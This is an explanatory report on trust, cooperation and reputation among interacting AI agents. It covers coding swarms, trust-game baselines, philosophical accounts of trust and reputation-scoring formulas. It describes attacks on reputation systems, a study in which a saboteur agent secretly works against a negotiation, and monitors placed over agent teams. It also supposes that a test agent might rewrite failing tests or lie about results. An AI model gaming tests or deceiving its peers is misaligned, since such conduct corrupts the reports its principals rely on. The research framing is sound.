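# Trust, Cooperation and Empathy Between Machines That Interact Without People

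## What is machine-to-machine social interaction, and where does it happen?

Machine-to-machine social interaction happens when computer programs interact and each acts on what it predicts the other will do. Examples include trading programs on a stock exchange and software assistants that negotiate a price or divide up a programming job. Engineers have built such programs for decades. Newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can write to each other in ordinary language about almost anything. Researchers have started to describe these interactions with words normally used for people, chiefly trust, cooperation and empathy.

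### Agents, instances, principals and peers

An *agent* is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts without approval for each one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that agents act, observe the results, and adapt. A *language-model agent* is an agent whose decisions come from a large language model. The model by itself only produces output, so developers wrap it in code called a harness, which assembles the model's instructions, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps records, and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task ends.

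An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. A *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A *peer* is another agent that an agent deals with, whether or not both run on the same model. When a shopper's agent asks a retailer's agent for a discount, the shopper and the retailer are principals and their agents are peers. If both agents run on the same model, they are also two instances of it, with the same training but opposite instructions, a situation with no close parallel in human bargaining.

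### What "without human involvement" means

Machines interact "without people" when nobody takes part in the exchange, reads it as it happens, or approves it before it takes effect. This is a matter of degree, and somebody has nearly always chosen the goal, written the instructions and paid for the computing.

Grimm, a tool used inside the hedge fund Situational Awareness, is near the supervised end. According to Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), it runs anywhere from two to more than a hundred instances of Anthropic's model Claude on one development machine. The instances talk mostly among themselves, but a person can join in through a web page. People were slightly less involved at OpenAI, where a team spent five months building a software product. According to Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), people directed the work and the company's Codex agents wrote everything,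 including the tests and documentation.

In more autonomous settings, people set the task and leave. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini gave 16 instances a shared codebase and let them work "without active human intervention". *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later team of 1,000 agents that Anthropic ran. No researcher steered the team, and even the reminders about remaining time came from a script. But a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline, and no agent had internet access.

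In the least supervised interactions, no person or monitor sees the messages. This can happen unplanned, for instance when two agents with different principals make a deal and each principal looks only at the receipt. Kalzumeus suggests that AI companies may be slow to sell multi-agent products because swarms of agents acting on live infrastructure sound risky, and links to an investigation of the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

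An experiment's position on this scale limits what it can show. If agents behave well while a classifier can block their commands, that doesn't show how they would behave if nothing could block them.

### What makes an exchange social

A weather station that sends a temperature to a database is only transferring data, because it sends the same number whatever the database does next. When two agents bargain, by contrast, the seller's offer depends on a forecast of what the buyer will accept, and the buyer's reply depends on a forecast of how low the seller will go. In this report, a program "expects" something of another if a different forecast of the other's behavior would have led it to choose differently. This doesn't require an inner life, and the forecast can be written out in words or encoded in learned parameters.

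Researchers define social behaviour differently. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, count behaviour as social if it influences the behaviour of other actors and those actors influence it in turn. For Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, even "weak" social action requires beliefs about another agent's mind, and "strong" social action adds goals about it, as when one agent wants another to believe or do something. Commitment, exchange and cooperation arise from delegating a goal to another agent and adopting another agent's goal as one's own. Two simple bots that keep undoing each other's edits are social under the 2024 definition but not the 1997 one. The test of expectation falls between the two definitions because it requires predicting what the other will do, but not a theory of what the other thinks.

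Exchanging messages is neither necessary nor sufficient for social interaction between machines. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to set anti-competitive prices without communicating. Castelfranchi complained in the 1990s that the field confused communication with social action, and the complaint still applies. Moltbook is a social network that hosts over two million agents, according to *Superminds Test* (2026), but *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that only 5% of the comments it studied there belonged to threaded conversations.

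### Where it happens

Financial markets are the oldest large setting for machine-to-machine interaction. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell in large volumes, fast enough to exploit a mispricing before it vanishes. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, they appeared in the mid-1990s and came to dominate trading in shares, currencies, commodities and futures around the world. Some appear to anticipate the market, because their trades predict the orders human traders place next. Most programs also react in similar ways to the same public news, so their actions correlate more closely than those of human traders. This usually steadies prices over short periods, but it can also set off a cascade. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the programs amplified a fall they had not started.

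Wikipedia's bots work far more slowly and in the open. They fix errors, add links, categorize articles and flag vandalism, and the site requires their owners to register and document them. There are far fewer bots than human editors, but they make a disproportionate share of all edits. Pairs of bots sometimes revert each other's changes for long periods. This would look like hostility between two people, but it may not be hostility between two programs. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpret most of these episodes as routine maintenance or as disagreements between the bots' human owners. Most of the bots follow simple rules, and they mostly react rather than forecast, so they are a minimal case of machine-to-machine social interaction.

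The numbers have grown fastest in teams of coding agents. The software company Cursor reported that hundreds of agents could work on a single body of code for weeks and make real progress. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor divides its agents into planners, which split a goal into pieces and delegate them, and workers, which carry the pieces out. An earlier swarm had peaked at roughly 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour, but by July 2026 the new system peaked at around 1,000 per second. Lin's team had both swarms rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. With one of the models tested, the new swarm passed 80% of a hidden test suite in four hours, while the old one got out of control and the team had to pause it before its second hour. The speed also brought failures that are rare in human teams, such as two planners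 building the same concept in different ways because neither knew about the other.

Anthropic's 1,000-agent team is a clearer example of social interaction. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They coordinated through a shared database where, Martin reports, agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. A claim is useful only if other agents expect the claimant to finish the task and so leave it alone. In Anthropic's earlier attempt at the same proof, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively until the researchers moved them to a purpose-built platform.

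These are companies' accounts of their own systems, on tasks that suit the method. A proof splits into parts more cleanly than most work does, and the 1,000 agents began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas already proved. In *Multi-Agents*, written for the coding company Cognition in April, Yan (2026) said that swarms of agents writing in parallel still saw little meaningful adoption, and that the arrangements that did work let several agents contribute ideas but kept the writing in a single thread. Lin's and Martin's later results weaken the doubt about whether parallel writing can work, but provide little evidence about how widely it is used.

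Commerce is the newest setting, and the one where peers most often have different principals. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Common formats such as the Agent2Agent protocol are meant to let agents from different makers deal with each other. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments by agents on a single blockchain, Base, by October. That count includes payments to any recipient, so trade between agents is only part of it, perhaps a small part.

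### The human baseline

To say that machines trust or cooperate "like people", we need a measure of what people do. For trust, the usual measure is a game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995).

1. Two strangers each receive $10. They stay anonymous, to each other and to the experimenters, and play once.
2. The first mover sends some amount *x*, from nothing to the full $10.
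3. The experimenters triple it, so the second mover receives 3*x*.
4. The second mover returns some amount *y*, which may be nothing.

The first mover ends with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and the second with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. Together they hold 20 + 2*x*, so sending everything doubles the total from $20 to $40. But a second mover who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first mover who foresees this sends nothing. Anonymity and the single round rule out reputation, contracts and punishment, so repayment depends wholly on the second mover. Sending money is therefore close to the working definition of *trust*: accepting a risk that depends on another party's conduct.

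People do not play as the money-only argument predicts. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of 32 first movers sent money, and that the average amount sent was $5.16. Second movers returned about $4.66 on average, so first movers nearly broke even. (The summary prints $4.56, but it also gives an average loss of 50 cents, which implies $4.66.) Second movers varied widely in how much they returned. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

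Another group played after reading a report of how the earlier pairs had behaved. First movers sent only slightly more, $5.36, but the average return rose to $6.46, so they now made a profit. Reading the report seems to have made second movers more generous, though the evidence is weak because the rise in returns was significant only at the 10% level.

The result has broadly held up. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, first movers sent 50% of their money and second movers returned 37% of what they had available, according to Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*. Kovacs and colleagues also ran the game with 7,236 people, in representative samples from six rich countries. First movers sent 60% and second movers returned 34%.

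They also found that the best predictor of how much a person sent was how much the same person gave away in a separate game where the recipient couldn't return anything. Expected returns and tolerance for risk also mattered, but less. So the amount sent measures generosity or a sense of fairness as well as trust, and the same ambiguity applies when two language models play the game.

For cooperation, the standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect, and score points:

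| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting (5 rather than 3 if B cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if B defects), and the same holds for B. But if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. The game is the simplest *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. When the players meet repeatedly, taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points a round, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. People generally do cooperate in such situations, but Tsvetkova and colleagues note that they cooperate less once they know their partner is a bot. Interactions between two machines should therefore be compared with those between two people rather than those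 between a person and a machine.

People also lose trust faster than they gain it. The psychologist Paul Slovic named this the asymmetry principle in 1993, and argued that events that destroy trust are more noticeable and carry more weight than events that build it. A single round of the trust game cannot show this asymmetry, which appears only over repeated dealings that include a betrayal.

Researchers have no standard game for studying empathy, and the word has several meanings. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what someone else is thinking or feeling. *Affective empathy* is sharing someone else's feeling while knowing that it is theirs. *Empathic concern* is being moved to act for someone else's good. *Emotional contagion* is taking on someone else's emotional state without separating it from one's own, as when one baby's crying makes other babies in a nursery cry.

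An observer can test cognitive empathy from behaviour alone, by checking whether the guesses are right. The other three terms, as psychologists use them of people, include a feeling or a motive, but an observer of machines has only their behaviour to examine. It is easy to use these terms when the evidence covers only behaviour. Tsvetkova and colleagues, for example, write of emotional contagion on the discussion site Reddit because users who answer openly automated accounts imitate the sentiment of the bots' posts. Their evidence is a match between words. It is reasonable to suppose that human users feel something when they write those words, but the same match between two bots would be evidence only about text.

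## Can one machine trust another, or only rely on it?

Philosophers usually separate trust from reliance. To *rely* on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, with no view of its motives, as people do with alarm clocks and bridges. Viehoff (2023) notes that the best-known accounts treat real trust as reliance grounded in something more. They disagree about what that is, and whether one machine can trust another depends on it.

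Suppose a software company uses two agents. The test agent runs the tests on a new version of a program and reports that they all passed. The release agent could rerun the tests in twenty minutes, but it accepts the report and publishes the new version. Does the release agent trust the test agent?

### Four accounts of trust

The modern debate starts with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill toward you. You accept that they could harm you, and you expect that they won't. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. The philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

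By this standard, the release agent probably only relies on the test agent. It needs a reason to expect an accurate report, and the test agent's past accuracy can provide one without any goodwill. Developers do train language models to be helpful, which can look like goodwill, but this training is mainly about helping users and may not extend to other agents.

Another part of Baier's account applies more easily to machines. She thinks the trusted party usually has some discretion over how to look after what you entrust to them, and can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive. The test agent also has discretion, for instance in deciding whether a test that fails only now and then counts as a failure. If it rewrites a failing test until the test passes, it has overstepped in much the same way.

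Later philosophers mostly dropped the emphasis on goodwill. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2021) cites Onora O'Neill's point that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Kearns's *Contextual Trust* (2022) describes Richard Holton's reverse case, in which a fraudster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. O'Neill's example matters more here because it suggests that one could trust a machine without first showing that it has goodwill.

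The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on incentives, whereas Baier had based it on goodwill. For Hardin, I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine, which takes more than happening to want the same thing. If the test agent belongs to an outside firm that wants repeat business, and the release agent accepts the report for that reason, the case roughly fits Hardin's account. But the interest in repeat business belongs to the firm rather than the agent. An instance that shuts down after one report has no future dealings to protect, though its training or instructions could make it act as if it did.

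Hardin's account also excludes some apparent trust between people. The first movers in Berg's trust game were anonymous and played once, so they had no encapsulated interest to count on, yet nearly all of them sent money. Hardin would have to call that generosity, or optimism about strangers, rather than trust.

*Principles of trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) was written with software in mind, and MAS stands for multi-agent systems. It treats trust as the mental state behind a decision to delegate, which carries risk. That mental state is made up of goals and of beliefs about the other party. *Trust as Dependence* (Singh, 2011) summarizes the idea as putting one's plans in another agent's hands. The release agent's goal is a version that works. It forecasts that the test agent can run the tests and will report them honestly, and it risks the release on that forecast. On this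 account, the release agent trusts the test agent if a forecast can count as a belief.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also recognise a simpler, non-social trust in objects and tools. We could find out which kind of trust the release agent has by telling it that the test agent's owner earns a bonus for every clean report. If it then reruns the tests, its decision takes account of the test agent's motives as well as its competence. Experiments that measure trust by costly checking use a similar idea.

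Nguyen's account is nearly the opposite, because it treats trust as a way of not deliberating. Someone who trusts a thing is disposed to accept that it will do its job and to resist reopening the question. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought, while a nervous beginner depends on it just as much but keeps worrying about it, and so doesn't yet trust it. People can trust the ground or their own memory in this sense, and they have to, because nobody has time to check everything.

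Suppose the release agent writes out its reasoning each time: the test agent has been right in 98% of cases and a rerun takes twenty minutes, so it should accept the result. Castelfranchi and Falcone would call this a model case of trust, but Nguyen would call it reliance, because the release agent is still questioning whether to believe the test agent. A release agent that reads "all tests passed" and publishes immediately would be closer to trust, as long as a trivial oddity wouldn't make it check.

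Nguyen also warns that when one part of a system trusts another in this way, accepting its output without question, the whole system works faster but errors spread through it. Nguyen borrows an example from the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which a computer subsystem plugs another system's number directly into its own calculations. That subsystem probably does not trust anything, because, unlike a language-model agent, it could not have questioned the number.

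Kearns has a good objection to Nguyen. A despot's aide may accept without question that the despot will invade a neighbouring country, and dread it, but it would be odd to say that the aide trusts the despot to invade. In the same way, a bidding agent may take for granted that a rival will undercut it without trusting the rival to do so. Trust seems to require that the one who trusts has a goal the expected act would serve, as the release agent does.

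### Trust as a track record

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), Mariarosaria Taddeo analyses *e-trust*, meaning trust in digital settings, without bringing in psychology. She describes how artificial agents that always choose the best option for their goals decide whether to trust each other.

1. It looks up the other agent's record on similar tasks and divides the successes by the attempts.
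2. It compares the result with a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that delegating is a better bet than doing the job itself.
3. If the record beats the threshold, it delegates the task and does not supervise.

An agent with no record gets no e-trust, though others may still deal with it warily, as Robinson Crusoe and Friday did with each other at first. The record can come from dealings with anyone, so two agents can have e-trust the first time they meet. E-trust covers only one kind of task, because an agent that is good at collecting data about purchases may be bad at keeping the data private.

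Taddeo treats e-trust as a property of a transaction rather than a separate bond between two agents. If A buys some good *g* from B, we can write the purchase as P(A, B, *g*) and e-trust as T(P(A, B, *g*)). The purchase can happen without e-trust, but then A has to spend time investigating B. Writing T(A, B) instead would mean that A trusts B with everything, as if trusting someone as an eBay seller meant also trusting them as a lawyer or an astronaut.

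Because e-trust saves effort, Taddeo proposes to measure it by the effort that remains:

*y* = (1 − 2*x*)³

Here *x* is the level of resources the truster uses, from 0 to 1, and *y* is the level of e-trust, from 1 (complete) to −1 (complete distrust). For the release agent, *x* could be the share of tests it reruns. If it reruns none, *y* is 1. If it reruns a tenth, *y* is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Rerunning half the tests gives 0, and rerunning all of them gives −1.

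These numbers rank cases, but their size means little. Taddeo includes the exponent to account for context and accepts other odd exponents. With an exponent of 5, rerunning a tenth of the tests gives 0.33 instead of 0.51. The formula also doesn't distinguish trust from haste. A release agent that skips the tests because it is out of time gets the maximum score of 1.

Taddeo assumes that we know exactly how an artificial agent decides, because its designer set either the criteria or the rules for learning them. But nobody can work out a large language model's criteria this way. E-trust therefore works better as a policy that an engineer could impose on language-model agents than as a description of how they decide on their own.

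Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational … Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, objects to any account of trust based only on track records. Suppose Jill knows only that Jack has done a task every time she asked. Buechner argues that she shouldn't trust him to do it again, because he may have done it only when he felt like it. I think the example supports a weaker conclusion than Buechner's. Jill needs to know something about Jack's reasons, but a stable liking for the task might do as well as a sense of duty. Still, the worry is serious for language-model agents, because an operator can change an agent's instructions between tasks while its record stays the same.

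### Trust as holding someone responsible

Buechner's own remedy, developed with Herman Tavani, is to add responsibility. In their model, A trusts B to do something under five conditions:

- A has a *normative* expectation that B will do it, meaning that A thinks it is the right expectation to have.
- B is responsible for doing it.
- A is disposed to expect B to do it responsibly.
- A's expectation could turn out to be mistaken.
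- Given all this, A develops a disposition to trust B.

The release agent's expectation could certainly be mistaken, but responsibility is hard to ascribe to a program. Kearns says that Buechner and Tavani's 2011 paper avoids this problem by using the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of *diffuse default trust*. When an airline overbooks a flight and turns a passenger away, the passenger feels let down by the airline, without having relied on any particular employee. The passenger trusted the organisation to make sure whoever filled each role did the job properly. Buechner and Tavani allow a program to fill such a role. The release agent can then trust the test agent as the holder of a role in the company's release process, and the company is responsible for how that role is filled.

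This works only as long as somebody is responsible for the process. If a dozen agents with anonymous owners carry it out, there is no company, such as an airline, to complain to.

Buechner has since added a requirement to the model that A trust itself before it can trust B, and for this A must understand the words "I" and "me". Buechner argues that no program can understand them, because no program has a self. A program could know that "agent D" is responsible for the tests without knowing that it is agent D. The full argument is in a separate book and depends on disputed claims about consciousness. In practice, a language-model agent that is agent D can read that agent D must run the tests, and then run them. The two sides would dispute whether that amounts to understanding "I". Buechner too resorts to roles, and allows that a program may sometimes stand in for a person in an institution.

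### Can anyone betray a machine?

Many people will object that all of this is beside the point, because trusting means making yourself vulnerable, and a machine has nothing to lose, so nobody can betray it. Taddeo does write of trustees betraying artificial agents, but for those agents betrayal means only that the trustee fails to do what it was trusted to do.

Suppose the test agent never ran the tests, and the new version crashes. At least three kinds of loss are possible. First, if the release agent's goal was a working release, it has failed, and we can establish this without knowing anything about feelings. Second, its principal, the company, has angry customers and refunds to pay. Third, a person in the release agent's place might feel hurt, but we have no good evidence that the agent feels anything. If it wrote that it felt betrayed, that would be weak evidence, because it learned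 to write from people who say such things.

A loss for the company isn't always a loss for the agent. If the company gave the release agent the goal "publish by Friday", the agent succeeded and only the company lost. The objection is right about that agent, because its success didn't depend on whether the report was true and it had no reason to check. But two agents that play a simulated game for points can lose even when no principal does.

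So a machine can have something to lose, and the objection has to rest on felt hurt. The usual answer defines betrayal by what the parties do rather than what they feel. One party counts on another, which has this information and acts against the first anyway, and the first then withdraws, warns others or demands repair. A program can do all of this, and can even respond differently to betrayal and disappointment, as Baier distinguishes them. An experimenter could check, for example, whether the release agent reruns only the latest tests after a test agent crashes, but reruns everything that agent ever reported after it lies.

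People, too, can trust without feeling anything at the time. Baier allows for unconscious trust, and Nguyen gives the example of a toddler who eats whatever a parent offers. But a toddler can still be hurt by a parent, so these examples show only that trust does not require a feeling while it lasts.

People say that their memory betrayed them, or that the ground did in an earthquake. In Nguyen's account, they had built these things into their own functioning, so the failure feels like the failure of a part of themselves. This suggests that a thing can be trusted without having a mind. It helps less with the question of whether a machine can trust, because the one doing the trusting in these examples still has a mind.

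The functional reply may also count too many things as trust. A network router that stops using a faulty link and alerts its neighbours has withdrawn and given warning, but hardly anyone would say that the link betrayed it. We can exclude the router by requiring that the trusting party forecast the other's motives, though such forecasts come in degrees. It is harder to say whether the test agent wronged the release agent or only the company. If it wronged only the company, the release agent's trust may really be the company's, carried out by a program. The functional reply also doesn't address whether the release agent feels anything, which Buechner thinks we may never find out.

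I think the release agent can trust the test agent in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense and in Taddeo's, and perhaps in Nguyen's. Nothing the release agent has done so far shows that it trusts the test agent in Baier's sense.

### What may be missing between machines

Even where machines trust in the functional sense, they may lack things that make trust work among people.

One is *vulnerability* that the other party notices and responds to. People sometimes trust in order to make someone trustworthy. Kearns gives the examples of parents who lend a teenager the car and shopkeepers who hire a former petty criminal. They know it may go badly, but hope that taking the risk will itself bring out better behaviour. This fails if the other party doesn't care that someone is counting on it. A language model might respond to such a gesture, since it has learned from people who do, but this needs to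 be tested.

*Resentment* deters cheating because people know that an angry victim may pursue a cheat even at a greater loss than the original one. It also shows the cheat that they owed the victim something. Taddeo's agents would just take their business elsewhere, which is enough to punish a cheat who needs more work, but not one who can take a single large gain and disappear. A programmer could write a rule that punishes cheats whatever the loss to the punisher, and this would deter those who knew about it without any anger.

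The opposite problem is how to stop punishing. People can forgive, which lets them offer another chance before the record justifies one. Baier says in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values that trust is "easily wounded and not at all easily healed". Taddeo's ratio is also quick to fall and slow to recover, but only because of arithmetic. A test agent with 99 accurate reports out of 100 scores 99%. One more false report lowers its score to 99 out of 101, about 98%, and it then needs 99 accurate reports in a row to return to 99%. If the lower score is under the threshold, other agents will stop giving it unsupervised work, so it can rebuild its record only while somebody checks.

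*Shared history* gives people evidence of how someone treats them in particular. It also makes the relationship worth keeping, and Hardin's account usually depends on that. An instance that starts each task with no memory of earlier dealings has no relationship to keep, but it can still read the other agent's record. Taddeo compares such a record to the founding date under a firm's name, as in "Smith & Son 1878", by which the firm offers its past good work as a guarantee of more. A family firm usually changes slowly, though, while a developer can replace the model behind the test agent overnight, and the new model will keep the old one's name and record.

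## How can a machine work out whom to trust?

An agent deciding whether to accept another agent's work needs evidence about that agent. It can look at the other agent's past behavior or ask for proof of its identity. Unlike people, a program can sometimes also read another program's code or learn that the two are copies.

### Scoring a track record

Stephen Marsh made one of the earliest attempts to express trust in numbers that a program could use, in the doctoral thesis *Formalising trust as a computational concept* (1994), and tried it out on a testbed of simple agents. Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, describe how it works. The amount that agent *x* trusts agent *y* is a number *T*ₓ(*y*), which runs from −1 up to, but not including, 1. Zero means that *x* knows little about *y* or doesn't care, while −1 is total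 distrust, which takes a reason. Marsh left out 1 because an agent with blind trust has stopped reasoning about the situation. (For Nguyen, that would be the clearest case of trust.)

How much *x* trusts *y* in a particular situation α also depends on how useful the situation is to *x*, *U*ₓ(α), and how important it is, *I*ₓ(α):

*T*ₓ(*y*, α) = *T*ₓ(*y*) × *U*ₓ(α) × *I*ₓ(α)

Multiplying these numbers can give strange results. If *x* distrusts *y* (−0.5) and expects the deal to do harm (−0.5), the two minus signs cancel, and *x* appears to trust *y* a little. Someone also has to supply the values for usefulness and importance. Many later models estimate only how likely the other agent is to do what it agreed to do.

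The *beta reputation score*, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, answers this by counting. Suppose the other agent does a job well with some fixed probability *p*, which nobody knows. Before any dealings, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A record of *r* good dealings and *s* bad ones then has a probability proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ, so values of *p* that fit the record count for more. The chance that the next dealing goes well is the average of *p* with these weights:

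∫ *p*ʳ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ˢ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ d*p* = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integral of *p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ is *a*!*b*!/(*a* + *b* + 1)!, so the ratio of the two integrals simplifies to (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). This is the same as starting every agent with one good dealing and one bad one on its record. A newcomer scores 0.5, and one success raises the score to 0.67. Taddeo's ratio of successes to attempts is undefined for a newcomer and would be 100% after one success.

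Take an agent with eight good dealings followed by two bad ones. Its score is 9/12, or 0.75. It would have the same score if the two bad dealings had come first, although most people would worry more about an agent that has just started to fail. The usual remedy is to multiply all older evidence by a *forgetting factor* at each step before adding the new dealing. With a factor of 0.8:

- After eight good dealings, *r* is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁷, or about 4.16.
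- Two more steps shrink it to 4.16 × 0.64, or about 2.66.
- The two bad dealings give *s* = 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.
- The score is 3.66/6.46, or about 0.57.

If the two bad dealings had come first, the score would be about 0.80. Forgetting also lets an agent recover from an old failure much faster than a plain ratio does. But it limits how much evidence an agent can build up. With a factor of 0.8, the total stays below the equivalent of five dealings, so even a flawless agent never scores above 6/7, or about 0.86.

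Whether 0.57 or 0.75 is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that accepting the work brings a gain *G* if the work is good and a loss *L* if it is bad, compared with not accepting it. Accepting pays on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 0.75. The agent in the example is exactly at that threshold without forgetting and well below it with forgetting.

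The release agent from the previous section saves twenty minutes by accepting a true report. If accepting a false one loses it ten hours, the threshold is 600/620, or about 0.97, and a new test agent would need 30 accurate reports in a row to pass. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the test agent could never pass, so a designer can't sensibly choose the factor without knowing how much time the release agent could save or lose.

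A newcomer, at 0.5, passes only when the possible loss is smaller than the possible gain. This fits the common practice of giving strangers small jobs first. But the formula applies to one deal at a time and leaves out what an agent could learn by trying someone new. An agent that followed it strictly might never discover that a newcomer was excellent.

### Other agents' reports, and how to fake them

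In a large market, most pairs of agents have never dealt with each other. They can still pool their experience by adding up everyone's good and bad dealings with the same agent. This gives them much more evidence, but lets anyone who can file a report change the score. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the main attacks, and the beta score shows how well they work:

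- *False praise.* An agent with two good dealings and six bad ones scores 0.30. If friends file 40 false reports of good dealings, it scores 0.86.
- *Bad-mouthing.* The same trick works in reverse against a competitor.
- *Fresh identities.* The agent with 0.30 drops its name and returns under a new one, at 0.50.
- *Mass fake identities*, or a *Sybil attack*. One party creates the 40 friends itself.
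- *Building a reputation to exploit it.* An agent does 98 small jobs well, then takes one large payment and delivers nothing. Its score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the score counts every dealing equally.

Some of these attacks have partial remedies. A system can weight each dealing by its value, which makes the last attack harder. It can start newcomers with a low score so that a cheat gains nothing from a new name, but honest newcomers then have to work their way up too. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) recommends making identities harder to obtain, which helps against both cheats who switch to a new identity and those who create many.

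Identities were very cheap in the largest open test so far, ERC-8004, a public system launched in January 2026 in which agents register on a blockchain and their clients rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the system's records on three blockchains up to May 13, including more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. The system blocks owners from rating their own agents only if they use their registered address, and it requires no proof that any work took place. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. Coordinated fake identities made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without those reviewers' ratings, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, had no valid rating left.

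Payments are harder to fake than ratings, because someone has to spend money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who work for the payments company Circle, built ratings from 66 million payments by agents. Their method starts from the sellers a buyer already uses and follows payments outwards through other buyers and sellers. One version measures how much "flow" can reach a seller along these paths. A thousand fake buyers can pay a fake seller as often as they like, but flow reaches them only through payments that connect them to the real buyer's network, so the narrowest connection limits their influence. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. This was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

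This is a large improvement on six cents, but the 66 million payments were worth only $6.1 million altogether, or about nine cents each, and an attacker with more to gain could afford to spend more. Payment records don't solve the problem of replaced models either. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that the classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal directly with replaced code.

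### What agents do with an accurate score

Even if nobody fakes anything and the scores are right, agents have to use them well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents do.

Five agents negotiated the terms of a project, such as where to build and how much compensation to pay. Each deal settled five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. Each agent had a private score for every option and a private minimum. The agents took turns proposing a deal, and the others voted. A deal passed with four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. If none passed within 15 rounds, the game ended with no deal.

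One agent was a saboteur that secretly wanted no deal but had to pass for an ordinary party with its own priorities. The other four could always have reached a deal without it, because every game had at least seven deals that met all their minimums.

The same five agents played 20 games in a row, each on a new problem, and the researchers repeated the series ten times for each condition. The agents forgot each game's transcript when it ended and kept only a trust score for each of the others. In one condition, the model counted good and bad conduct after each game, such as a kept promise or an unexplained reversal, and ordinary code used the counts to calculate the beta score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In two other conditions, the model did the scoring itself, once with a fixed set of criteria and once without.

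The study concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because the other models either agreed almost every time or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In the main setting, where two of the four honest agents were told to bargain hard, honest agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in at least 82.5% of their assessments by the fifth game. The beta score was the most dependable method, ranking the saboteur last in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments over the whole series. It worked mostly by raising honest agents' trust scores to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a newcomer's starting score.

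But when the agents simply received their scores, no method raised the number of deals significantly. In a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, Grok reached a deal in 45.5% of games without any scores and 35.5% with beta scores. It did much better when its instructions also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes:

| Grok, one hard bargainer | Games ending in a deal |
|---|---|
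| No scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores, no instructions | 35.5% |
| Beta scores and instructions | 68.5% |
| Random scores and instructions | 55.5% |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, and instructions | 49.0% |

The last two rows suggest that the instructions alone weren't enough, since neither shows a significant rise over no scores. The instructions mainly helped agents act on their scores, rather than form better ones. When the researchers gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed, the rate was 66.0%, so the uninstructed agents' scores had already identified whom to trust, but those agents had failed to act on them.

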